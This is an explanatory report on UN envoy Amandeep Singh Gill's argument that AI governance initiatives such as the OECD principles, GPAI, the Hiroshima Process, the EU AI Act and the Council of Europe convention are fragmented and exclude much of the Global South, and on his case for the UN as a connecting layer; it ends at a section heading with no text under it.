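# Amandeep Singh Gill on fragmented AI governance and the United Nations as a link between initiatives

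## Gill's office and the AI governance initiatives he has in view

AI governance usually refers to the laws, treaties, technical standards and voluntary codes that guide how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Such efforts have multiplied since 2019. Individual countries have written domestic rules, the European Union has passed a law for its 27 members, and groups of mostly rich countries have agreed on shared principles. Each effort has its own membership, vocabulary and requirements, and nothing ensures that they fit together. This is called fragmentation. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, argues that these efforts leave gaps between them and exclude much of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). He wants the United Nations to connect the existing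 initiatives without replacing them.

### The envoy and his post

Gill comes to the subject from arms control. An Indian diplomat since 1992, he represented his country at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2016 to 2018 and chaired the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, according to his interviewer Wendell Wallach in the Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023). That group decides by consensus, so its chair can propose wording but cannot impose it. In 2018 and 2019 Gill co-led the secretariat of the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a 22-member group chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. Secretary-General António Guterres made him technology envoy in June 2022. Since 1 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Who we are* page, his title has been Under-Secretary-General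 and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and he leads the UN office responsible for those technologies.

In the 2023 interview Gill described the post as "the focal point within the UN system for technology issues". It gives companies and civil society groups that find the UN bewildering a single point of contact. Within the UN, the envoy tries to prevent duplicated work among agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union, which handles connectivity, and the UN Development Programme. Wallach asked whether this put Gill in charge of the agencies' own programmes, and Gill said it did not. In a later interview, BMZ Digital.Global's *5 Questions for…Amandeep Singh Gill*, he listed his office's five areas of work: digital cooperation, dialogue with groups outside government, advice to the UN's leaders, coordination across the UN system, and support for the Global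 Digital Compact.

At the UN, the power to make rules belongs to the member states, not to Gill's office. The states negotiated the Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. In it they committed themselves to a scientific panel on AI and to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reported that the Dialogue was due to open in Geneva in July 2026. Gill's office can prepare such meetings and follow up on what states promised in them, but it cannot oblige a government or a company to do anything.

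The post also depends on the Secretary-General. Guterres is stepping down after a decade, and his successor will decide whether Gill stays on. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of the next Secretary-General critical.

Much of the argument that people associate with Gill also appears in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Guterres convened the body in October 2023, and Gill was one of its 39 members, who came from governments, companies, universities and civil society and served in a personal capacity. The report records a majority consensus, so no member had to agree with every line. A sentence in it is therefore weak evidence of what Gill himself thinks, unless he has also made the point in his own name. The report is the source of the often-repeated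 count of 118 countries that took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

### The initiatives outside the UN

The oldest of these efforts is the short Recommendation on AI that the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted in May 2019. It centres on the OECD AI Principles. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first adherents as the 36 countries then in the OECD, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The five principles are for anyone who builds or runs AI systems and cover matters such as transparency, safety, accountability and respect for human rights. Five further recommendations cover governments' own policies. The Recommendation is not legally binding, and states outside the OECD can adhere to it. White & Case's *AI Watch* put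 the number of adhering governments at 46 in July 2021 and notes that the G20, which includes China and India, based its own AI principles on the OECD's.

The OECD revised the principles in 2024, and they remain the common reference for most of the plurilateral work that followed. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* presents them as a foundation for interoperability, the ability of different rules, standards and reporting systems to work together while each stays in force. By May 2023 governments had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives in over 70 jurisdictions to an OECD database of policies that follow the principles. Because the entries are self-reported, the figure is better evidence of interest than of compliance.

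The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate forum in which governments worked with outside experts. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 15 founding members, including the European Union, India, Mexico and the United States. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI and kept its own name. The merged body had 44 members, made up of the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, and the OECD now counts 46 members.

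GPAI makes no rules for its members. To join, a country must commit to the 2019 Recommendation, as the OECD (2024) said in announcing the merger. The detailed merger proposal (OECD, 2024) also requires the consensus of the full membership. The announcement expressly invited developing and emerging economies to join. The OECD's *GPAI Council meeting co-chairs' summary statement 2026* (2026) records that ministers meeting in February 2026 wished to expand "on the basis of shared values".

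The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Callegari and Alaamer, in *Diverging paths to AI governance*, describe its three parts: guiding principles, a code of conduct and a reporting framework. Under the code, organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems should look for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. The reporting framework is a standard set of questions that companies answer publicly about how they do these things. All of it is voluntary, including the reporting. The G7 governments wrote the texts, but other countries can support the process by joining a Friends Group, which had over 50 countries and regions by late 2025.

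The EU's AI Act is ordinary law, with regulators and fines behind it. As the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains, it sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. At the top are nine practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Below them come high-risk uses, among them software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Systems with limited risk mainly carry duties of transparency, and the rest carry almost none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. (EU documents abbreviate "general-purpose AI" to GPAI as well, which has nothing to do with the partnership.)

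Much of the Act now applies, but its heaviest obligations, those for high-risk systems, do not. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives February 2025 for the first bans, August 2025 for the chapter on general-purpose models and 2 August 2026 for most of the remaining rules. The ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The high-risk obligations apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. The EU postponed these dates partly because the technical standards were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the amending act's entry into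 force to 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

A country can sign up to the AI Act only by joining the EU or its single market. But the Act covers firms anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) points out. A Kenyan company that sells job-application sorting software in Germany, for example, falls under it.

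The Council of Europe, a human rights body in Strasbourg with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first AI treaty designed to bind the states that join it. The convention requires each party to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must assess risks and effects, document systems that could significantly affect people's rights, and give those people a way to complain and enough information to contest a decision. Each state largely decides how to meet these requirements. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

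Under the convention's separate rule for private companies, a party must address the risks they create, but it can choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records declarations that already differ. Norway will apply the principles directly, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will meet the obligation through the AI Act. The EU's declaration is one of the few formal connections between two of the initiatives.

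As of late October 2026, the convention bound nobody. It enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Of the 21 signatories, which include Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay, only the EU had ratified it, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. Because the EU is not a member state, its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

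Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped draft the convention and may sign it now. Other non-member states have to wait until it is in force. They then usually write to ask for an invitation, which every existing party must approve, according to a note on accession from the Council of Europe's treaty office (2025). Non-member states that join also help pay for the monitoring.

The AI summits have no charter and no list of members. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration with the EU on the risks of the most advanced models. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each host chooses whom to invite and sets the agenda, and the official focus has drifted from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. The joint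 statements are not binding, and a government can decline to sign, as Britain and the United States did in Paris. Countries also use the summits to make announcements about other forums. Saudi Arabia announced its entry into GPAI at the New Delhi summit, as Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) reported.

### National, regional, plurilateral and universal efforts

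Gill's argument depends on who may belong to each initiative, so they are grouped here by membership. A national initiative covers one state. Callegari and Alaamer contrast three national approaches. The United States combines voluntary frameworks with state and federal measures, Britain has existing regulators apply common principles, and China relies on registration, security reviews and control of content. A regional initiative draws its members from one part of the world, and the AI Act is the clearest example. A plurilateral initiative joins a limited set of states from any region, as the OECD, GPAI and the G7 do. The summits are also plurilateral because attendance depends on the host. The Council of Europe convention is partly regional and partly plurilateral, because a European organisation runs it but Canada, Japan and Uruguay have signed.

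A universal effort is open to every state from the start, and three such instruments on AI predate the Global Digital Compact. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 with the support of all 193 of its members at the time. It covers policy areas including data, education and gender, and opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI. Both resolutions passed without a vote despite the rivalry between their sponsors, but all three instruments are recommendations.

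The instruments that include all states impose no binding duties, but the AI Act, the only one here with enforceable duties already in effect, admits the fewest states.

| Initiative | Kind | Legal force | Who belongs | How an outsider joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Plurilateral | Voluntary | 46 governments (July 2021) | Adheres to the text |
| GPAI | Plurilateral | Voluntary | 46 countries and the EU | Consensus of all members |
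| Hiroshima Process | Plurilateral | Voluntary | G7; over 50 countries and regions as Friends | Friends Group |
| EU AI Act | Regional | Binding, with some duties delayed to 2027–2028 | 27 EU states | Only through the EU or its single market |
| Council of Europe convention | Regional and plurilateral | Binding on parties once in force | 21 signatories, one ratification | Drafting states sign; others need a unanimous invitation |
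| AI summits | Plurilateral | Voluntary | Varies by summit | Host's invitation |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Universal | Voluntary | UNESCO's member states | Joins UNESCO |
| General Assembly resolutions | Universal | Voluntary | All 193 UN members | Joins the UN |

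## The argument that existing initiatives leave gaps and leave countries out

Gill makes his case a piece at a time, in interviews and speeches. Put together, the pieces form an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI's supply chains and effects cross national borders.
2. No AI governance initiative outside the UN covers the whole world.
3. Separate initiatives do not become compatible unless someone works to connect them.
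4. The present set of initiatives is therefore unfair to the countries outside it, and less effective than a connected set would be.

### The premises

Gill used the interview he was giving BMZ Digital.Global as an example of how digital matters cross borders. Once online, it would pass through servers in several countries, cables with various owners and networks under different laws. GeekWire (2026) reported that by May 2026 he was citing another example, the global response to Mythos, an AI model that the American company Anthropic had kept from broad release because of cybersecurity concerns. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, points out that the minerals and training data behind AI come from all over the world, while each country's rules end at its border.

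Few people would dispute any of this, but the Advisory Body goes further and concludes that such a technology "necessitates" a global approach. A supply chain through ten countries needs cooperation among those ten. The Advisory Body observes that leading AI companies often have more influence over how people use their systems than most countries acting alone, and that the most advanced systems are becoming more expensive to build. Both observations suggest that the few governments that host the leading companies matter most for the most advanced systems. The case for including every country is stronger for cheap and widely available systems, because a fraudster can use one from anywhere.

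Gill's most consistent argument is about membership. In February 2023 he told the Carnegie Council that no forum except the UN gives every country a place. That September, Peltz (2023), in *The UN’s tech policy chief is optimistic about AI*, asked him what the UN could add. He began with inclusiveness and said the UN would bring in many more countries than "some of the very important existing initiatives". He was blunter in July 2024, in TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill*: "A few countries, a few institutions with partial membership, can't do this." Membership patterns support his argument, since every initiative outside the UN either limits who may join or has attracted only some states.

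Gill seldom names the institutions he means. In these interviews, he does not judge the G7, the OECD or the Council of Europe by name. He told the Carnegie Council about the EU's approach, but only as one way to regulate AI in health, and he added that others might do it differently. *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (Cheney, 2026) reports that he also spoke well of India's 2026 AI summit as a bridge for developing countries. The pointed criticism of named plurilateral initiatives comes from the Advisory Body.

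Gill told BMZ Digital.Global that jurisdictions "struggle with interoperability". The Tribune's *UN tech envoy Amandeep Singh Gill calls for inclusive, unified global AI* reported that he warned of "growing fragmentation" in a speech in New Delhi after states had adopted the Global Digital Compact. He said countries were developing different rules and sometimes "competing for control over data and computing infrastructure". The Advisory Body says, more cautiously, that nothing ensures plurilateral and regional initiatives will work together.

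This premise is the most open to doubt, because some initiatives have already connected without the UN. The G20 used the OECD principles, GPAI merged with the OECD, and the EU made a declaration under the Council of Europe convention. But each of these connections is between bodies with overlapping memberships, so they are poor evidence that the EU's rules will become compatible with China's, or with those of a country that belongs to none of the groups.

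The conclusion rests on both fairness and effectiveness, but Gill mostly argues from fairness. He told TIME that he wanted the Global South's needs to shape AI governance, "so it's not someone deciding 'this is good for you. Please take it.'" At Davos in 2024 he added a political reason, saying that the Global South's distrust of richer countries will grow, with geopolitical consequences, if it has no meaningful part in AI (GZERO Media's *AI is an opportunity to build trust with the Global South*).

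The argument from effectiveness comes mainly from the Advisory Body. It criticises "selective plurilateralism", in which a chosen group of states sets the agenda, builds relationships and shares information among its own members. The Advisory Body argues that such a group can defeat its own purposes, which include compatible rules, global safety and a shared understanding of the science. For instance, a group that exchanges reports of AI accidents will hear less about accidents in countries outside it. This risk is plausible, but the passage names no initiative that has failed because of it. The Advisory Body has firmer evidence about agendas, as it lists topics that matter greatly to some regions but get little attention in the major initiatives, including access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict.

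### The three gaps

The Advisory Body groups the failings of the present arrangements into three gaps. The representation gap is that some countries are absent from the forums that discuss or agree on AI rules. The Council of Europe convention is an example. Of the 11 outside states that helped to draft it, seven came from the Americas, and the others were Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See, according to EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024). No African state took part, nor did China or India. An African government that joins later will have to accept a text that others negotiated.

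The coordination gap is the lack of any mechanism that makes separate initiatives compatible. For example, by mid-2024 the main international standards bodies had 117 standards related to AI, up from three in 2018, but no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". Two companies can therefore each meet a safety standard and mean different things by "safety". The UN has a coordination gap of its own. In a survey of 57 UN entities in February 2024, the 44 that replied reported 50 documents on AI governance, and the Advisory Body found no overall strategy behind the UN's work in this area.

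The implementation gap is the difference between what governments and companies have promised and what they do, partly because they lack money and skills. The Advisory Body cites estimates that giving every country a basic capacity in AI would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports work towards the Sustainable Development Goals, opened a funding stream for digital transformation in 2023. When the Advisory Body reported in September 2024, that stream had funded only one project, worth $250,000. In 2023, Gill warned the Carnegie Council that "people will get tired of principles" if nobody puts them into practice.

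### The count of 118 countries

The best-known evidence for the representation gap is the Advisory Body's count of participants in seven non-UN initiatives. The sample consists of the OECD and G20 AI principles of 2019, a GPAI ministerial declaration of 2022, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention.

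Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. Two countries took part in six, five in five, seven in four, ten in three, 23 in two and 21 in only one. The other 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none. Nearly all of them are in Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America or the Caribbean:

| UN regional group | Members | Took part in none of the seven | Share |
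|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The results for the best-connected countries partly reflect which initiatives the Advisory Body chose. Only seven countries belong to the G7, so including a G7 statement meant that no more than seven could take part in everything. The OECD and GPAI also had largely the same members, which exaggerates the gap between the best-connected countries and the rest. The figure of 118 is more reliable, but it also depends on the choice of initiatives, because adding another can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

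Regional instruments do not count, so no country gets credit for belonging to the European Union or the African Union. A government that helped to shape the AI work of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations can therefore be among the 118. The Advisory Body also left out UNESCO's Recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions. The General Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus, so including either would have left no country in the bottom group. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to test whether anything outside the UN covers the world. But it means that the 118 are absent from a set of mostly rich-country forums, not from all international work on AI.

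A larger weakness is that six of the seven items count endorsements, and a government can endorse a text it had no part in writing. (The Council of Europe item counts participants in the drafting.) A country can also have far more influence than its endorsements suggest. China can score at most three out of seven, because it does not belong to the G7, the OECD or GPAI and did not help to draft the convention, while Italy scores seven. Yet advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability remain concentrated in China and the United States, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes.

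Counting later declarations would change the numbers but not fix this weakness. Any of the 118 countries in the bottom group that signed the statement from the 2025 Paris summit or the 2026 New Delhi summit would leave that group, even if it had no say in the text. Britain and the United States declined to sign in Paris, so adding that statement as an eighth item would remove both from the top group, even though refusing did not make either country less important to AI.

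Other developments since 2024 have not changed the figure of 118 countries left out. GPAI's two newest members are Malta, whose regional group had no countries among the 118, and Saudi Arabia, which was already counted as a participant because it belongs to the G20. The Council of Europe convention is still closed to states that did not help to draft it.

The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, also found a wide imbalance when it counted AI policy instruments for *Governance Gaps* (2025). Its database contains 734 instruments, from laws and national strategies to voluntary commitments. They come from 78 countries and regional organisations, so at least 115 UN members have none in the database. The United States has 131, while sub-Saharan Africa has 15. The institute cautions that some governments publish less than others, so the database may miss some of their work.

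In the same data, the Global South's share of new instruments rose quickly, from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024. Poorer countries are therefore less completely left out than the figure of 118 might suggest. But this growth does not make national policies more compatible, since each new one has to fit with the others.

### No seat, other people's rules, and no computing power

The count measures only whether a country has a seat, not whether its companies must follow rules made elsewhere. For example, Kenya had no vote on the EU AI Act, which its firms must follow when they sell AI systems in Europe. Joining the OECD or being invited to an AI summit would not give it a vote, because only the EU's own institutions can amend the Act.

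How much this matters depends partly on whether the Act's rules spread beyond firms that sell in Europe. Its supporters expected a strong "Brussels effect", in which companies and other governments adopt EU rules and make them global. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts that expectation with the view that the Act is one approach among several, open to influence from the others. The influence of EU rules is less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media, according to *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025). The Act's duties for high-risk systems have been delayed and do not yet apply, so nobody has much experience of what they cost exporters. For now, the burden falls more on particular firms than on whole countries.

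Gill has spoken more forcefully about countries that lack computing power and data. In a May 2026 speech, he spoke of an "immense concentration of tech power and wealth" in a few zip codes. GeekWire's report of the speech states, in the reporter's words, that researchers and developers across Africa have fewer than 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) for training models with local-language data. The figure covers only GPUs available for that purpose, not all GPUs on the continent.

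GeekWire presented this as already true. When Gill repeated the phrase in Geneva on 6 July, he was forecasting what would happen "if we don't get this right", according to the footage notes in the United Nations' *GENEVA / AI GOVERNANCE INTERVIEWS* (2026). Conditions are already unequal enough to support GeekWire's version. The Igarapé Institute cites the Advisory Body's finding that, in 2024, none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country.

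At a 2025 event described in Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025), Gill objected to "data being sucked into a few places" and proposed that countries build shared data sets and develop models together, which would reduce the resources each needs. Local data matter partly because of language. Gill told TIME that broadly trained models have limits in local languages, and cited Bhashini, an Indian project that lets farmers use AI in their own language and with their own data.

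Joining a governance initiative does not give a country any of these resources. A country could join all seven of the sampled initiatives and still have no chips, and China has plenty of chips but belongs to few of the initiatives. Gill's remarks about zip codes are therefore good reasons to spend money on infrastructure, data and training in poorer countries, but they do little to support the rest of his argument, that someone needs to connect the existing rules. He does link capacity to governance. In 2024 he told TIME that inclusion in governance was the most important thing for the Global South, and put building capacity second. In the 2026 speech, by GeekWire's account, he said that governance frameworks mean little to countries without the capacity to take part.

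### Early selectivity and open membership

It may be sensible for AI governance to begin in small groups, and the Advisory Body calls selectivity "understandable at an early stage", when governments are still experimenting and competing over norms. It says global representation becomes more important as governance matures. But it does not say how to tell when governance is mature, and the signs at the end of 2026 are mixed. The OECD principles are seven years old, while the Council of Europe convention is not yet in force and the AI Act's heaviest duties do not apply for another year.

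Gill gave a better reply in his remarks to the Carnegie Council. Experiments help other countries only if somebody compares the results, and he argued that without regular meetings to follow up on shared principles, governments cannot tell whether they are making progress or learn from one another. Governments can compare results and still regulate differently, and Gill told BMZ Digital.Global that AI governance must leave room for diverse regulatory approaches.

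Several of the initiatives are also open to more countries. The Advisory Body names the OECD principles, the Hiroshima Process and the Council of Europe convention in a footnote, but doubts that open membership will bring in enough countries, quickly enough, to keep pace with the spread of AI. Slow growth so far supports that doubt. The Hiroshima Friends Group started in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, and by late 2025 it had grown only to somewhere over 50. GPAI had six members from outside the OECD after the merger, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion*, and has since added two. These numbers do not show why growth is slow. Some governments may have tried to join and met obstacles, and others may see little to gain.

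Open membership could largely resolve the complaint about compatibility, since a country that adopts the OECD's definitions late can write rules as compatible as a founding member's. It does much less to resolve the complaint about fairness, because the latecomer still signs a text that other governments wrote. That is close to what Gill described to TIME as someone else deciding what is good for you.

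## The case for the UN as a connecting layer

Gill's plan would connect existing rules without replacing them. It depends on interoperability, which requires less of governments than several arrangements that people confuse with it.

### What interoperability asks of governments

Two sets of AI rules are interoperable if both stay in force and work done to satisfy one, such as a test or a risk assessment, can be used under the other. Harmonisation goes further, because both places adopt the same rules. Under mutual recognition, each place keeps its own rules but accepts the other's approval, so a product approved in Nairobi can be sold in Berlin without a new review. A central regulator would make one decision for everybody. Interoperability leaves every government free to review a product itself and refuse it.

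Official usage distinguishes less strictly between interoperability and mutual recognition. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), for example, presents mutual recognition as one possible form of interoperability. Keeping the two separate is useful because a government gives up far less control by reading a foreign test report than by accepting a foreign approval.

At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, a facilitator compared interoperability to a travel adapter, which lets a laptop work abroad even though countries keep their own sockets and voltages. The remark appears in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a machine-made transcript of the session on safety. Interoperability in AI governance is harder than the comparison suggests, because the volt has an agreed definition and standards bodies have not yet agreed on one for "safety".

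The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI pairs "horizontal" interoperability between regimes, such as the EU's and Japan's, with "vertical" alignment between each regime and norms that states already share, such as the UN Charter and international human rights law. Alignment matters because two governments could make their systems fully interoperable and still both violate people's rights, for instance by agreeing on a common format for lists of dissidents. The Advisory Body ranked seven possible international functions from softest to hardest and placed this pair second, just after scientific monitoring and well before peer review and enforcement.

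### A Kenyan triage tool in three markets

Suppose a company in Nairobi makes software that ranks patients by how urgently they need care, and wants to sell it to hospitals in the EU, Japan and the UK. The EU would probably classify the software as high-risk, so the AI Act's postponed duties would eventually apply to it. Japan based its guidelines and its national AI law on the OECD principles, according to Yoichi Iida, an adviser to its government who spoke in Geneva. The UK leaves AI to its existing regulators.

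The session's Costa Rican co-chair proposed five things that governments could make compatible first. For the Nairobi company, they would work roughly like this:

| What governments would share | What the company would save | What it would still face |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Rewriting its explanations for each market | Different evidence required under the same word |
| Comparable risk classes | Working out from scratch how each market would class the tool | Different duties attached to similar classes |
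| Documentation | Two of three technical files, apart from local additions | Three reviews, three sets of fees and possibly three answers |
| Linked incident reporting | Separate reports of the same dangerous error | Separate decisions on withdrawal and on who pays for harm |
| Multilingual tests | Designing a new test method for each language | Fixing the tool if it does badly in German or Japanese |

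Syed Ahmed of Infosys told the session that a shared vocabulary was not enough and that somebody had to match different AI rules requirement by requirement. Infosys, a technology company that works under many countries' rules, had tried to build an AI model to translate between them, but had trouble with words such as "transparency". Under the ISO standard, Ahmed said, a model has to be explainable, while under the EU AI Act a company has to supply evidence such as system logs. The two requirements serve much the same purpose, but a company that had met one would still have to do the work for the other.

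Japan has had more success. Iida said that Japan and South-East Asian countries, particularly Singapore, were comparing the G7's Hiroshima framework with their regional one for advanced AI, and had found far more similarities than gaps. But the Hiroshima framework is voluntary, and similar codes of conduct may not satisfy a regulator who enforces a law.

Businesses told the Advisory Body that inconsistent standards raise their costs, and Gill said in Geneva that the burden falls especially on small firms and developers from low-income countries. Chatham House expects common test methods to spare such developers duplicate certification. That would happen only if regulators also agreed to accept one another's tests, which is a form of mutual recognition. The Costa Rican co-chair treated mutual recognition as something to work towards later.

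As an example of a practical step, Gill suggested linking regulatory sandboxes, which are trials that a regulator supervises before a product's wide release. A trial in Nairobi could then produce evidence for regulators in London or Tokyo. He also said fragmentation lets developers move to places with weak oversight. Common paperwork would make compliance cheaper, but it would do little to stop companies that move to avoid the rules.

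Connecting governance initiatives may matter less to poorer countries than chips and cables. The Nairobi company, for example, would probably rather have a reliable data centre than interoperable rules. In a survey for the Advisory Body in August 2024, about 70 experts rated the importance of 13 barriers that make it harder for poorer countries to benefit from AI. Poor technological infrastructure came first, with an average of 4.46 out of 5. The lack of international governance, interoperability and standards came last, at 3.71, though the experts still thought interoperability mattered.

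### Gill's three reasons for the UN

Governments can do much of this work without the UN, as Japan and Singapore have shown. Gill argued to Peltz in 2023 that the UN should be involved because of its inclusiveness, legitimacy and authority.

The UN has a clear lead on inclusiveness. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries came to the Geneva meeting, more than three times the membership of GPAI. On that figure, at least 30 UN members sent no delegation, although Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the meeting as the first AI forum to bring all 193 members together.

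Being included does not guarantee influence, though. The Costa Rican co-chair said that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. She argued that countries with the most computing power also have more say in which risks get measured and which languages get tested. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a related event in Geneva agreed that international AI forums had created places to talk but had not moved from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for affected communities. Gill had anticipated this problem, telling Peltz that a big tent needs a process that is "not just about ticking the box on everyone being there".

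He used "legitimacy" to mean the UN's record of helping countries manage nuclear, chemical, biological and space technology. Much of that record belongs to treaty bodies with powers that the connecting layer lacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear activities under comprehensive agreements that 182 states have signed. The UN's aviation agency sets standards that allow a plane from New York to land in Geneva without a new safety audit, and governments enforce those standards by restricting access to their markets.

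The Advisory Body discusses both and warns against copying either. Nuclear technology depends on specific materials, many of them under state control, and civil aircraft are easy to tell from military ones. Neither is true of AI. Another of its models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to combat money-laundering. It works without a treaty, and its recommendations are now widely accepted, so a body can evidently earn legitimacy without starting at the UN.

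Gill said governments can tie commitments on AI to the UN's human rights treaties, which bind the states that have joined them. He did not claim that the General Assembly's resolutions on AI are binding, and they are not. If an AI system shuts out a whole community, a government may already have a duty under those treaties to stop it, and Gill said this creates "a kind of compliance pressure".

That argument is good for discrimination but poor for most of the items in the table above, because no human rights treaty specifies what a triage tool's safety file should look like. The UN's authority is therefore weakest on the technical matters that make up most of interoperability.

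### From a watchdog to "glue"

In 2023 Guterres called for something much stronger, an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, as Fox News' *UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency* reported. Gill spoke of urgency in the same article, but his quoted remarks concern risks and a "governance gap in the institutions", not a watchdog. The article adds that only member states could create such an agency. By September Gill was telling Peltz that governments needed a common understanding of the risks, of which governance tools work, and of what kind of "agile, distributed model" to build.

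The Advisory Body had instructions to consider a new agency but decided not to recommend one for the time being. In its consultations, it had heard that the case for monitoring, verification and enforcement powers had not yet been made, that such powers would first need a treaty, and that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The prospect of AI systems that nobody could control, or trace back to a responsible person, company or state, might change this assessment, though the Advisory Body acknowledged that a response could by then come too late.

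It recommended seven lighter things instead:

1. A scientific panel to report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks.
2. A policy dialogue, twice a year, in which governments and others compare their rules and can volunteer information about serious incidents.
3. A standards exchange to keep a register of definitions and standards and to find what is missing.
4. A network of training centres that share expertise, computing power and data.
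5. A global fund for countries that cannot otherwise get access to these resources.
6. A framework for AI training data, with common definitions and model agreements.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support all of this as the "glue".

Under this plan, the exchange would bring together the organisations that already write technical standards, and the UN would not write new ones itself. The office would help regional and plurilateral initiatives cooperate at lower cost. The Advisory Body also ruled out global governance of every aspect of AI, which it called "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests differ too much.

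States took up part of the plan. In the Global Digital Compact, they committed to the panel and the dialogue, called on standards bodies to work together on interoperable AI standards, and asked the Secretary-General for ways to fund AI capacity through voluntary contributions. General Assembly resolution 79/325 set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. The Dialogue has one session in 2026 and one in 2027, rather than two a year. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, its purpose is to discuss cooperation and share lessons, a much narrower role than negotiating rules.

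Military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate, as Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* noted. The Advisory Body had listed armed conflict among the topics that the major initiatives neglect, so the Dialogue will not address that gap.

The Scientific Panel's 40 members assess existing research but do not tell governments which laws to pass. According to Chatham House, the preliminary report they presented in Geneva found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument around the world, most of them voluntary and many of them created by companies. Shared evidence helps a connecting layer separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. Regulators in Nairobi and Tokyo may accept different levels of risk and still agree on what research shows about how often triage software misses a heart attack.

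### The "dialogue of dialogues" in Geneva

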